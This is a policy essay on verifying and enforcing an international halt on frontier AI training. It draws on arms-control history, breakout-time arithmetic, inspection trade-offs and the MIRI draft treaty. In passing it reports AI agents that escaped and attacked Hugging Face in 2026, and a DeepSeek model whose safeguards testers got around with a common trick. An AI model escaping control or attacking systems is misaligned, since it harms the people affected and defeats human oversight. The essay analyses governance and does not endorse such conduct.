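Anthropic argues that democracies should secure a clear lead before relying on cooperation with China. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse. AI could remove the need for them. On this view, a Chinese victory might establish a form of rule that nobody could later overthrow, so losing would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Anthropic also says that better AI could reach Chinese forces within weeks, which would leave rivals little time to react.

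Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take less care. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. In tests by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These differences are serious, but they concern misuse by customers and are little evidence of which country could control a superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were American.

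The case for a US lead is strongest as a plan to tighten export controls first and halt development later. But Beijing has an obvious reason to resist, because the halt would come just when the United States was furthest ahead. The Cairo Review warns that either country would respond if the other approached AGI, possibly by attacking data centres. Uncertainty about who was ahead would increase this danger.

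In 2017, Amodei warned that an American race with China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", a remark The Cairo Review quotes against his later position. In the early 2025 interview, he found it hard to imagine the two countries slowing down much, but thought they might cooperate more if strong evidence emerged that AI was about to act against human interests. The agents that escaped in 2026 are some evidence of this, but they fell far short of the threat to humanity he had in mind.

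### What the leader and the follower would lose

A halt could preserve the leader's advantage or erode it. The leader would keep its better models, but it would stop improving them while the follower trained up to the cap, copied published methods and built more chips. A lower cap would stop more of the work that gives the leader its advantage. The MIRI draft sets its cap below the current frontier, which makes this problem worse for the United States.

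For the follower, by contrast, a halt makes its inferiority permanent if existing models stay in use and nobody may train better ones. China could reasonably ask why it should stop half a year behind and stay there for decades. A halt agreement might let the follower catch up to an agreed level first, or give it access to the leader's models, but each concession would make the leader less willing to sign.

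Expectations about how the gap will change matter as much as its present size. A leader that expects its lead to grow has a reason to delay a halt, and so does a follower that expects to catch up. Anthropic says the gap in computing power is widening, while Beijing is investing heavily to close it. If both governments expect their relative position to improve, neither will want to stop now. A halt should be easier if each fears that its position is about to worsen.

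Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that a large lead can make a joint halt harder. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if neither side cut corners on safety. By their formulas, the follower could raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader paused, whereas the leader could raise its own only from 88% to 97% by racing while the follower paused. The follower would therefore join a pause only if it thought catastrophe was about 3.6 times as bad as victory was good, compared with 1.6 times if the two were level. This counts against Anthropic's claim that talks go best when the United States is far ahead.

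But the model understates how much the leader would lose by pausing. In the model, pausing means developing superintelligence with full safety precautions, so someone still wins, usually the leader. A halt lasting decades would deny the leader that win.

### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what a lead is worth if there is no halt, or if one collapses. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

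If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

safety level = lead / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader has only a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise that to 60%. The formula supports Amodei's point that a lead gives room to slow down, but it gives equal support to those who would rather improve relations with China.

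The next table shows the chance of disaster when the model's capability range is set to 1, so that differences in capability can matter as much as differences in safety.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

These figures are not forecasts, and the first column is unrealistic because it assumes that teams don't know their own capability. But the comparison matters for inspections, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners. If inspections revealed exactly how capable each side's models were and the halt then collapsed, the race that followed could be more dangerous than the one before the halt. Inspectors would do better to report whether forbidden training had taken place and reveal as little as possible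 about what the models could do.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspection can also expose a state to attack, since inspectors might recruit spies, find weaknesses or choose targets. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but anything else it reveals may help the other side in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would reassure the inspecting state without endangering the inspected one.

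Their theory implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could reach an agreement however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would see cheating at once and could respond as well as it could have without the agreement, while both sides avoided the cost of competing. This applies less neatly to a halt on AI, because the honest side would have stopped its own work and would need time to restart. But it shows why inspection methods that report only a "pass" or "fail" are worth so much effort.

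AI is a hard case for the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when the forbidden activity is small, quick, possible at many sites and similar to civilian work. Under a strict cap, a forbidden training run fits all four descriptions. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma in which states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Inspectors could confirm that every data centre was shut much more easily than they could separate permitted from forbidden work, but few governments would accept a total shutdown.

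The trade-off is sharpest where companies and the military share a data centre. Its job records might show when an intelligence agency was busy and what kinds of systems it was running. A tour of the building would show where the power and cooling were vulnerable, which would help anyone planning sabotage. Sources disagree about how closely China's AI companies and military are linked. Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Cairo Review describes the leading Chinese developers as civilian firms with little or no connection to the military. Even if they are, the military could still run their models on shared machines.

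Suppose compliance requires a two-thirds chance of detection, as in the earlier example. Power meters at a shared site might detect cheating 50% of the time and reveal little else, but that would be too low to deter it. Full job records might raise the chance to 90%, but they would also reveal military work, so the host would refuse to hand them over. If the gain from cheating is 10, the meters would be enough if the penalty rose from 5 to more than 10. Better technology might also make cheating not worthwhile by raising the chance of detection without exposing the records.

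Governments could also move military work to separate sites that inspectors don't enter, but that would be tolerable only if those sites were too small to break the cap. Under a strict cap, sites that small would be of little use to a modern army, so secrecy would be a much bigger obstacle to agreement than under a loose cap.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections burden a closed state more than an open one, because they may reveal corruption, dissent or economic weakness as well as military secrets. China might therefore resist inspections even if it meant to comply with a halt, and Washington would probably take the resistance as a sign of cheating. The United States mistook Iraq's resistance to inspections for cheating before the 2003 war.

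Rivals sometimes reach agreements despite deep distrust. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can create an opening for arms control. At such times, states that had expected their rivals to deceive them sometimes take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

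## What arms control between rivals has caught and missed

Washington and Moscow signed arms control treaties for decades while each suspected the other of cheating, sometimes correctly. Those treaties, and the global agreements on biological, nuclear and chemical weapons, are the best evidence on what inspectors find, what they miss and how long they take to discover violations.

### A ban without inspectors

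Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but nobody inspects them. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the original British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators took both out. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

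At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. It grew to 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven plants that could start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The Soviet Union hid much of the work behind Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation. *Nuclear blindness*, a history of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, estimates that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years, a modest sum compared with spending on nuclear weapons research.

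In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the United States had no right to inspect the site. According to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, firm evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, became the programme's first major defector. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 14 years.

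The programme continued after it was exposed. American and British leaders and officials raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in September 1992 a Russian deputy foreign minister admitted that the violation had continued until March of that year. Russia also promised in September to open its military laboratories to visitors, but talks on the details ended in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

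Without inspections, a state that had given up its weapons also couldn't prove it. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but until 1971 the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret programme continued. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this deception did not drive the Soviet decision to cheat. Even so, Soviet leaders who believed the agent would have had no way to find out that he was lying.

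The West survived this long violation partly because it had other defences. Soviet delivery systems could reach no part of the continental United States except Alaska, and NATO had nuclear weapons to deter their use in Europe. A secret AI project that ran undisturbed for 14 years might leave its rivals with no comparable defence.

### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, with inspectors from each side watching the other. Over 13 years, the United States carried out 540 inspections and the other parties carried out 311, according to Ambassador Stephen Steiner in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). Each side also stationed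 monitors around the clock outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in May 2001, and the best-known violation came later. Russia probably began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*.

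Russia allegedly disguised its 9M729 missile by splitting up the tests. The INF Treaty let countries use a fixed launcher to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft at ranges over 500 kilometres. Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. A laboratory could similarly evade a training cap by dividing a forbidden run into several permitted ones.

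The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in July 2014. Russia denied wrongdoing, accused the United States of its own violations, and pressed for details that would reveal how American intelligence had found the missile. Russia did not admit that the missile existed until Washington published its designation, and then said its range was legal. The public case rests almost entirely on American intelligence, so outsiders can't easily check it. A government that accused a rival of hiding a data centre would face the same choice between convincing others and protecting its sources.

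By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russia then announced its own moratorium on deploying such missiles, but cancelled it in August 2025. Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* describes both countries acquiring new weapons in the range the treaty had banned.

START, signed in 1991, was part of a separate series of treaties limiting long-range weapons. It allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile or bomber, so inspectors didn't have to count every warhead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*. Negotiators could similarly assume that any chip outside a monitored site is training at full speed. Both sides completed their reductions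 by the deadline of December 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, and the treaty expired in 2009.

Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each side declared its totals twice a year. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a missile or submarine base, pick one missile, and count its warheads.

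Suppose Russia had put undeclared warheads on 10% of its missiles. Ten random checks would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one of those missiles. If only 1% of its missiles had them, the chance would fall to about 10%. The inspections were therefore much better at deterring large-scale cheating than at catching a few extra warheads.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to restart them. By February 2023 the two sides had completed 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications under the treaty. That month Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data. The United States then withheld its own data. Russia had last declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association.

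The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not exceed the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024, even though the United States had gone nearly two years without Russian data and almost five without inspections. But the United States could not certify compliance, because Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. According to the report, inspections would have reduced this uncertainty but not removed it.

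New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian long-range nuclear forces without a binding limit for the first time since 1972. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. NTI's *The End of New START* quotes Donald Trump calling the offer "a good idea" and later saying, "If it expires, it expires." RFE/RL reported that an American official denied on 17 February that the two sides had even an informal deal to respect the limits.

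China has never joined an agreement limiting its long-range nuclear weapons. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that Beijing refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In 2024 Beijing also suspended strategic talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. The same objections could block a halt on AI, where China is again behind and the trade restrictions cover chips. The Federation considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will work on each other's territory any time soon, and suggests relying on satellites that each side agrees not to obstruct. That could work for missile silos, but satellites can't show what a chip is computing.

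### Nuclear sites, declared and undeclared

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the others mainly by accounting for their nuclear material. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. If that much bomb-ready material goes missing, the agency aims to notice within a month.

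Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same site and at secret sites elsewhere. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere, and with help from a defector and American intelligence they uncovered the programme within months. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take samples at undeclared places, but only in countries that accept it.

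Inspectors caught North Korea much faster. When inspections began in 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Chemical analysis showed that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste sites, and the IAEA demanded to see them. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

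Iran hid its enrichment work for about 18 years until an exiled opposition group exposed the site at Natanz in August 2002. Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples there in 2003, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow.

A 2015 agreement then put Iran under much closer monitoring. It was designed so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran began openly exceeding them the following year. By June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. After Israeli and American strikes that month, Iran suspended cooperation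 with the agency, and inspectors could no longer account for the stock. The monitoring had worked, but it could not preserve the agreement once a party wanted to leave.

### The inspection nobody asked for

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and uses inspections to check compliance. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) observed.

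Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory. The host can cover up sensitive equipment but can't refuse the inspection. The convention's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. Governments probably feared retaliation, the embarrassment of finding nothing, and questions about how they had chosen the site.

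The deadlines would also be too long for AI. The host may take up to 108 hours to let inspectors into the site after they arrive in the country. In that time, an undeclared data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete almost two training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

Syria was outside the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. Under American threats of force and a plan negotiated by Washington and Moscow, it joined within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried the last of these away in June 2014. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and in April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for the 2017 attack.

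Even then, nobody requested a challenge inspection. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation, so OPCW members created their own team in 2018 to identify attackers. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Syria did not offer full cooperation until new leaders took over after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Inspectors had overseen the removal of a very large declared stockpile, but they could not establish that nothing remained.

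### What exposed the cheating

| Case | When it began | When others found out | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the treaty took effect | 1989 | A defector |
| Iraqi enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspections after a lost war, a defector |
| North Korean plutonium | 1992, with a false declaration | 1992 | Samples and satellite images |
| Iranian enrichment | Mid-1980s | 2002 | An exile group, then samples |
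| Russian 9M729 missile | Late 2000s, with the first tests | By 2013 | American intelligence |
| Syrian chemical weapons | 2013, with a false declaration | From 2014 | Inspectors' questions, then an attack |

Routine inspections worked best when a state lied about material that inspectors could sample. They worked badly when the forbidden work was elsewhere, and the first lead then usually came from a defector, an exile or a spy. This is a reason to spend heavily on informants and intelligence when enforcing a halt on AI, as well as on equipment for declared data centres.

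The table leaves out cheating that never came to light. It also leaves out cheating that inspections deterred, which nobody can count, though deterrence may be the largest benefit of inspections. The U.S. State Department points to this effect in New START, under which Russia risked exposure if it gave a false warhead count for a base that inspectors might visit.

### Building the tools before the trust

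Rivals have sometimes developed ways to check on each other before they were ready to rely on a treaty. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over how to measure the explosions held up ratification for years. The United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Some seismologists replied that the rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look bigger than they were.

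Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help resolve the dispute, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. At a summit that December, the two governments agreed to hold one test in each country, with scientists from both sides measuring the yield. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The second took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, about nine months after the agreement.

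The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed showed the size of the explosion. In a second statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said the tests had proved the method effective and unintrusive. That claim was a negotiating position as well as a scientific finding, since Washington wanted Moscow to accept CORRTEX for routine use. The final rules, agreed in 1990, allowed both CORRTEX-style and seismic measurements. The treaty took effect that December, more than 16 years after the two leaders signed it.

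American and Chinese engineers could run an experiment like the one in 1988 on a rack of chips that neither side considers secret. Each side could try to hide a training run from the other's power meters, and both would learn how far to trust the readings. They could do this without first signing a treaty or even agreeing that a halt is desirable. But the 1988 experiment took place during a thaw, after Gorbachev had come to power and signed the INF Treaty. It shows that rivals can run joint tests before they have confidence in a particular treaty, but not that they can do so during a confrontation.

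### How far chips resemble uranium

Researchers who design AI agreements borrow heavily from this history. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues argue that extreme shared risks can lead even rival powers to cooperate, and that a frightening event can speed this up, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA already uses satellite images to plan its inspections. They suggest that a promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites, like the one in START, would help monitor data centres.

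The comparison with arms control works best for the supply of chips. Like bomb-grade material, chips are hard to make and come from few plants. The monitors at Votkinsk stood outside a missile factory and checked what came out, and inspectors at a chip-packaging plant could do much the same. The civilian use of chips doesn't rule out control either, because the IAEA already monitors hundreds of civilian nuclear facilities.

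Nuclear inspectors can tell peaceful uranium from bomb material by measuring its enrichment, which is typically below 5% for power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Examining a chip would not show whether it trains forbidden models or answers customers' questions, because the chips are physically identical. Enriched uranium also leaves particles that can survive a building's renovation, as they did in Tehran, while an AI laboratory can delete its logs.

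Verifying a halt would also mean counting far more items. New START allowed each side 800 launchers, while companies have bought about 20 million frontier AI chips. A 1% error in the warhead count would have been about 15 warheads, too few to change the balance between two arsenals of that size, but a 1% error in the chip count would be about 200,000 chips, enough to exceed even the loosest proposed training cap within months.

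Destroying an AI model is also less final than destroying a missile. After inspectors watched a Pershing or SS-20 missile being destroyed, replacing it would have required a factory to build another. A laboratory that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have a copy on a disk elsewhere. Stopping new models from being trained is therefore much easier than getting rid of existing ones.

Some scholars think these differences make the nuclear comparison misleading. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, rejected nuclear governance as a model for AI in 2023, soon after OpenAI's leaders suggested an international agency like the IAEA. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that efforts to stop AI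 from spreading would be hard to enforce and would leave society fragile if they failed.

Horowitz's objection is strong against a treaty on AI in general, since nobody could inspect every use of AI, just as nobody could inspect every use of electricity. It is weaker against a rule covering only the largest training runs, which need equipment that few people own. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection grows stronger as training gets cheaper, because more people could then break the rule.

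Harack and colleagues think AI agreements that resemble older deals on sensitive technology, such as civilian nuclear energy, can be verified about as well as those deals were. An agreement to supply chips to another country might be one example. But they consider rules about what computers may calculate a fundamentally new problem.

Governments may not have time to repair an AI inspection system after a failure. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, it took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, which strengthened nuclear inspections. If the computation needed to train a given AI model fell by a factor of three each year, a forbidden training run would drop below the approval threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues in about four years. The IAEA's goal of detecting a diversion of nuclear material within a month would also be too slow for AI under a cap of 10^24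 FLOP, because a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed that cap in less than a month. A month would be fast enough if the cap were 10^27 FLOP.

Restrictions on AI research have a less encouraging precedent than limits on chips. Like biological weapons work, AI research needs little distinctive equipment and can be hidden inside civilian institutions. Negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention dropped both inspections and a proposed ban on research, and the Soviet Union then built its biological weapons programme under the cover of a biotechnology organisation.

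## Responding to a violation

A violation can continue even after it is discovered. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for more than two years after a defector exposed it. Governments that discover a forbidden AI project may have only weeks to act, and they have few good options if the project belongs to the United States or China.

### How much time there is

Breakout time is the time a party needs, once it decides to break the rules, to reach the forbidden result. To stop a breach, other governments have to detect it, decide what to do and make the response work within that time. For a training run, most of the breakout time is

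training time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak speed achieved).

A million H100-equivalents at 50% utilisation perform about 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP a second. They would take about 12 days to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a published 2025 estimate for a leading model. A hundred thousand chips would take about four months, and ten thousand would take more than three years.

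Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, or how many failed attempts would come first, so the twelve-day figure is not a forecast of when a violator could build it. A violator would also have to gather staff, connect the chips and prepare the data, though it could do much of this in secret beforehand. The real breakout time may therefore be much longer, but a government planning its response can't count on that. A violator could breach a strict cap much sooner, since a million chips would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 34 minutes.

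Sanctions take much longer to work than an AI training run takes to finish. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran agreed to the main limits in July 2015. In those eight and a half years, a million chips could have completed more than 250 training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP each. The council has also kept North Korea under sanctions since the country's first nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that the penalties were not enough to stop it.

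Iran and North Korea are only two cases, so they can't establish how long sanctions generally take to work, and they leave out any government that gave up a forbidden project because it feared sanctions. But both countries are much weaker than the United States or China, which suggests that sanctions on either great power would work more slowly, if at all.

### The ladder of responses

Governments usually start with mild responses and move to harsher ones if those fail. The speeds in the table are rough judgements.

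| Response | How soon it takes effect | Could it move the United States or China? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Days | Yes, if the breach was a mistake or a company acted alone |
| Publicity | Days, once the accuser agrees to reveal evidence | Rarely by itself |
| Loss of benefits | Days to months | Not much, since these two countries would provide most of the benefits |
| Cutting cloud access | Hours | Only if the project depends on rented chips |
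| Cutting chip supply | Years, as existing chips wear out | China more than the United States, and less as Chinese output grows |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Doubtful |
| Resumption by the other side | Weeks to months | Yes, but it ends the halt |
| Cyber sabotage | Hours, after long preparation | It could delay a project |
| Military force | Hours to days | It could destroy known sites, at the risk of nuclear war |

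Consultation is an underrated response to a violation. Many early breaches would be ambiguous. A laboratory might miscount its FLOP, for example, or a company might defy its own government. A private warning lets that government stop the run without admitting anything in public. But a deliberate cheat could use the warning to speed up the run or move the chips.

The economic responses work best against smaller countries. Under the MIRI draft, a member may keep using its AI chips as long as inspectors can check them, and a country that imports all its chips would have a lot to lose. The United States and China would be much harder to pressure. Either could veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, and each could retaliate against the other, for example through Chinese restrictions on rare earths. Even a complete chip embargo would leave the million chips in the example running.

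Resuming development is the most believable threat, because a government that caught its rival cheating would probably want to resume anyway. Whether it could catch up in time depends on how quickly it could restart. Suppose one country secretly trains a model on 100,000 hidden chips and needs 117 days to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its rival has a million declared chips but needs 60 days to reassemble its staff and code, and then 12 days to train. The rival can finish first only if it discovers the hidden run within 45 days. If the halt has lasted so long that reassembly takes 110 days, even immediate detection would be too late.

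A government could restart development faster by keeping a trained team and tested code ready. These preparations would reassure its own public but alarm its rival, because they would also help the government cheat. Resuming development also brings back the danger the halt was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

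### Fewer chips, or chips that someone can switch off

Governments could lengthen the breakout time by keeping fewer chips. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep it about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. To stay a year away from completing a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a country could keep only about 32,000 H100-equivalents. If better algorithms continued to cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about six weeks.

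Scrapping the chip factories as well would add much more time. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, and others would almost certainly notice. They still decided against it because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, so the longer breakout time isn't clearly worth losing every service that runs on the chips. The chips would also cost hundreds of billions of dollars to replace.

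Deep cuts would also make hidden chips more valuable. Today, 30,000 hidden chips would be a tiny share of the world's computing power. If every country kept only 32,000, a country that hid 30,000 more would have nearly twice as many chips as any honest rival, and no rival could respond by restarting a million chips. Cuts therefore help only if inspectors have already found nearly all the existing chips.

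The alternative is to keep the chips but make them easy to disable. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. They could require new chips to get regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or they could put the most important data centres in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. Scher and colleagues describe these options but leave them out of their draft, which they say relies on minimal deterrence.

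A switch could stop a million chips within minutes, without an explosion or a vote. But a state planning to cheat with hidden chips could begin by shutting down its rival's declared ones. A switch that only paused chips for a few weeks would be less tempting to misuse, and would still cover the 12 days in the example. Switches can't stop undeclared chips, however, and owners might learn to bypass the switches on declared ones.

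### What the MIRI draft allows

Under Article XI of the draft, any member can raise a concern with another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The drafters took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and admit that five may still be too long. A member that isn't satisfied with the answer can ask the Executive Council to help settle the matter or to order a challenge inspection. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.

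Even if the council decided immediately, inspectors might not enter until six days after the first complaint. By then, a million chips would have completed half of the 12-day run. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

Article XII, the most drastic part of the draft, defines those actions. They include sabotaging AI development through cyber operations, seizing chips, and using military force to destroy AI hardware. A member may take them against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if there is "credible evidence" that the target is trying to build superintelligence or "imminently intends" to. Evidence of an unauthorised run above the draft's limits would be enough, whatever the run's purpose.

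The article also sets limits on the use of force. Protective actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may not use an attack to take territory or change a government. As soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement explaining the attack's purpose, its targets and what would end it. Other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or to retaliate against it.

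Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences in advance. They also argue that explicit limits make abuse less likely than an unwritten understanding would. Both arguments are reasonable, but the limits depend on words that two hostile governments would read differently. "Credible evidence" might be secret intelligence that the attacker refuses to show. The promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet the requirements, and the target could claim that the attack did not.

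A state also can't escape these provisions by leaving the agreement. It has to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it keeps them and starts training, the others may still attack. A state that ignored its obligations could complete about 31 training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in those 12 months on a million chips.

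### When the accused can block the verdict

The Executive Council's consensus rule makes no exception for a member accused of cheating. If either the United States or China accused the other, the accused country could block the challenge inspection, the finding that it had broken the rules and the call for sanctions. Each country can also veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including an order to pause one of its own training runs.

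The same rule works quite well against any other country. If the United States and China agreed that a third country was cheating, they could order an inspection the same day, and the accused country would have no vote. The procedure therefore works better against the countries with the fewest chips than against the two that matter most.

An accused great power could block the verdict but not all of the evidence, because the technical body must pass everything it receives to both governments, and each runs its own verification effort. A large run without written approval from both countries' inspectors is also a breach, regardless of what the council decides. But undeclared sites have no inspectors, so the veto on challenge inspections would seriously weaken enforcement there.

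Article XII lets a single member act without the council's permission, so a veto cannot prevent the action. The council reviews any attack afterwards, but if the attacker sits on the council, a finding against it needs its own vote. Between the United States and China, the draft therefore amounts to mutual threats, because either could attack the other's data centres, call it a protective action and block any finding against itself.

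This is hard to fix while the council has only two members. Taking away the accused's vote would make the accuser the only judge. More members would help, but neither government is likely to accept a rule that lets others outvote it on its own security. A more modest change would copy the Chemical Weapons Convention and let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects. With two members, either could then inspect the other without its consent. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would keep a hostile government from using them for constant harassment.

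### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that rivals would threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, starts from the claim that great powers would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build something that might dominate or destroy them. If everyone expects this, nobody gains by trying. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

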